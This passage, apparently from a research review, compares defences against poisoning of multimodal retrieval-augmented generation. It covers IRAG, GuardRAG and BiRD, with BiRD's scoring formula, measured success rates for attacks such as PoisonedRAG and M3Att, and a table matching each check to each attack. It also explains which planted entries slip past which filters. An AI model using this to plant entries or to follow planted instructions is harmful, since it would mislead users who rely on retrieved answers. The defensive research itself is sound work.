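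Comparison with other entries works only if honest entries are retrieved and contain information about the dress. In MultimodalQA, a single image and caption answer each question. The other four retrieved entries may be about different people, in which case they can't contradict a poisoned entry. Famous events have plenty of coverage, but people are more likely to need retrieval for obscure subjects, which may have only one source. IRAG, another defence from 2026, combines tests of whether image and text match with what its designers call hazard separation, which works across several references. According to Liu, Lai and colleagues, IRAG also depends on other entries, because it needs several redundant references for each query.

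An attacker's entries can also outnumber the clean ones. Poisoned-MRAG plants five pairs per question, so the results may contain only white dresses. If one clean entry is still retrieved, a check that removes outliers would delete it.

Several defences for text retrieval therefore look for the opposite sign, a group of entries that agree too closely. *GuardRAG* (2026) retrieves extra passages, groups them by meaning and prunes groups that look coordinated. According to the paper, the pattern may be too weak to detect when only a few poisoned passages appear among the results, and honest passages that agree with one another can also look coordinated. Removing outliers suits a single planted entry and removing clusters suits a group of five, but the operator doesn't know how many entries were planted.

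BiRD looks for closeness in rankings. It retrieves 20 passages, then uses each passage as a query of its own and compares the ranking it produces with the ranking for the user's query. With $r$ for the passage's similarity to the query and $\rho$ for the correlation between the two rankings, the score is

$$S=\frac{r}{1-\rho}$$

BiRD removes passages that score above 2.5. A passage with a similarity of 0.8 scores 8 if its correlation is 0.9 and 1 if its correlation is 0.2. Poisoned passages score high because they are close to both the query and one another.

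Gao, Sun and colleagues tested 27 combinations of dataset, retriever and generator, with five poisoned passages per question. On average, BiRD reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 87% to 23%, but it also reduced accuracy on a clean corpus from 79% to 68%. Accuracy with BiRD was higher under attack, at 73%. This is probably because the honest passages that answer the question in a clean corpus are the ones closest to the query and to each other, so BiRD misclassifies them as a coordinated group, which is also *GuardRAG*'s second limitation.

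BiRD didn't help against a second attack, which plants instructions for the generator. The attack's average success rate was 28% without the defence and 29% with it. Gao, Sun and colleagues say that their threshold generalises well to this attack, but they base this only on a comparison with other defences, most of which did worse than having no defence, and leave out the undefended system.

The ranking signal may also be weaker for images. If $q$, $d$ and $x$ are the embeddings of the query, the planted entry and any other entry, all of length 1, then

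$$|d\cdot x-q\cdot x|\le\|d-q\|=\sqrt{2-2\,(d\cdot q)}$$

If a passage has a similarity of 0.98 to the query, their similarities to any other entry can differ by at most 0.2, so their rankings of other entries must be alike. For a planted image with a similarity of 0.35 to a text query, the difference can reach 1.14, so the rankings need not be alike. The modality gap keeps even a successful poisoned image far from the query. BiRD has no published test on images.

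There is little evidence from multimodal retrieval. Yang and colleagues tried discarding retrieved items with low cosine similarity to the rest, but the M3Att attack still worked most of the time. Its planted X-rays are unusually typical, so such a filter is least likely to remove them.

Comparing near-duplicates looks like the most promising use of other entries, though it too is untested. An altered photograph remains very close to its original, so if the corpus contains both, a search for near-duplicates should find the pair, and a model can then look for the difference. For the pub in Chester, the model would find red downspouts in one photograph and black in the other. The operator would then know that the colour is in dispute. The comparison wouldn't show which photograph is genuine, but upload dates might help.

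### Which check bears on which attack

In this table, "tested" means researchers measured the check, or something close to it, on multimodal entries of that kind. "Argued" means the answer follows from how the check and the attack work. BiRD and *GuardRAG* don't count as tests because they cover only text.

| Check | False caption, real photograph | Generated matching pair | Optimised pixels, matching text | All-query image | Altered detail |
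|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-caption similarity | Tested: scores overlap | Tested: caught 0% | Tested: caught 0% | Tested: caught 0%, on very few entries | Argued: near random |
| Generated captions or questions | Argued: catches visible lies | Argued: misses | Argued: misses | Argued: catches | Argued: misses, unless an independent caption gives the detail |
| Upper limit on query similarity | Unknown | Unknown | Tested on M3Att: modest effect | Argued: catches until the attacker aims lower | Argued: misses |
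| Counting appearances across queries | Argued: misses | Argued: misses | Argued: catches only entries aimed at many queries | Argued: catches | Argued: misses |
| Second encoder | Argued: misses | Argued: misses | Argued: catches some | Argued: catches | Argued: misses |
| Retrained encoder (DSPrompt) | Unknown | Argued: misses | Tested: ranked first for 18% of queries or fewer | Tested: ranked first for under 1% | Argued: misses |
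| Separate answers from image and caption | Argued: catches visible lies | Argued: misses | Argued: misses | Argued: catches, since neither half answers | Argued: misses, unless the caption gives the detail |
| Other retrieved entries | Argued: needs honest entries on the same point | Argued: needs honest entries on the same point | Tested on M3Att: little effect | Argued: needs honest entries among the results | Argued: catches if the original is in the corpus |
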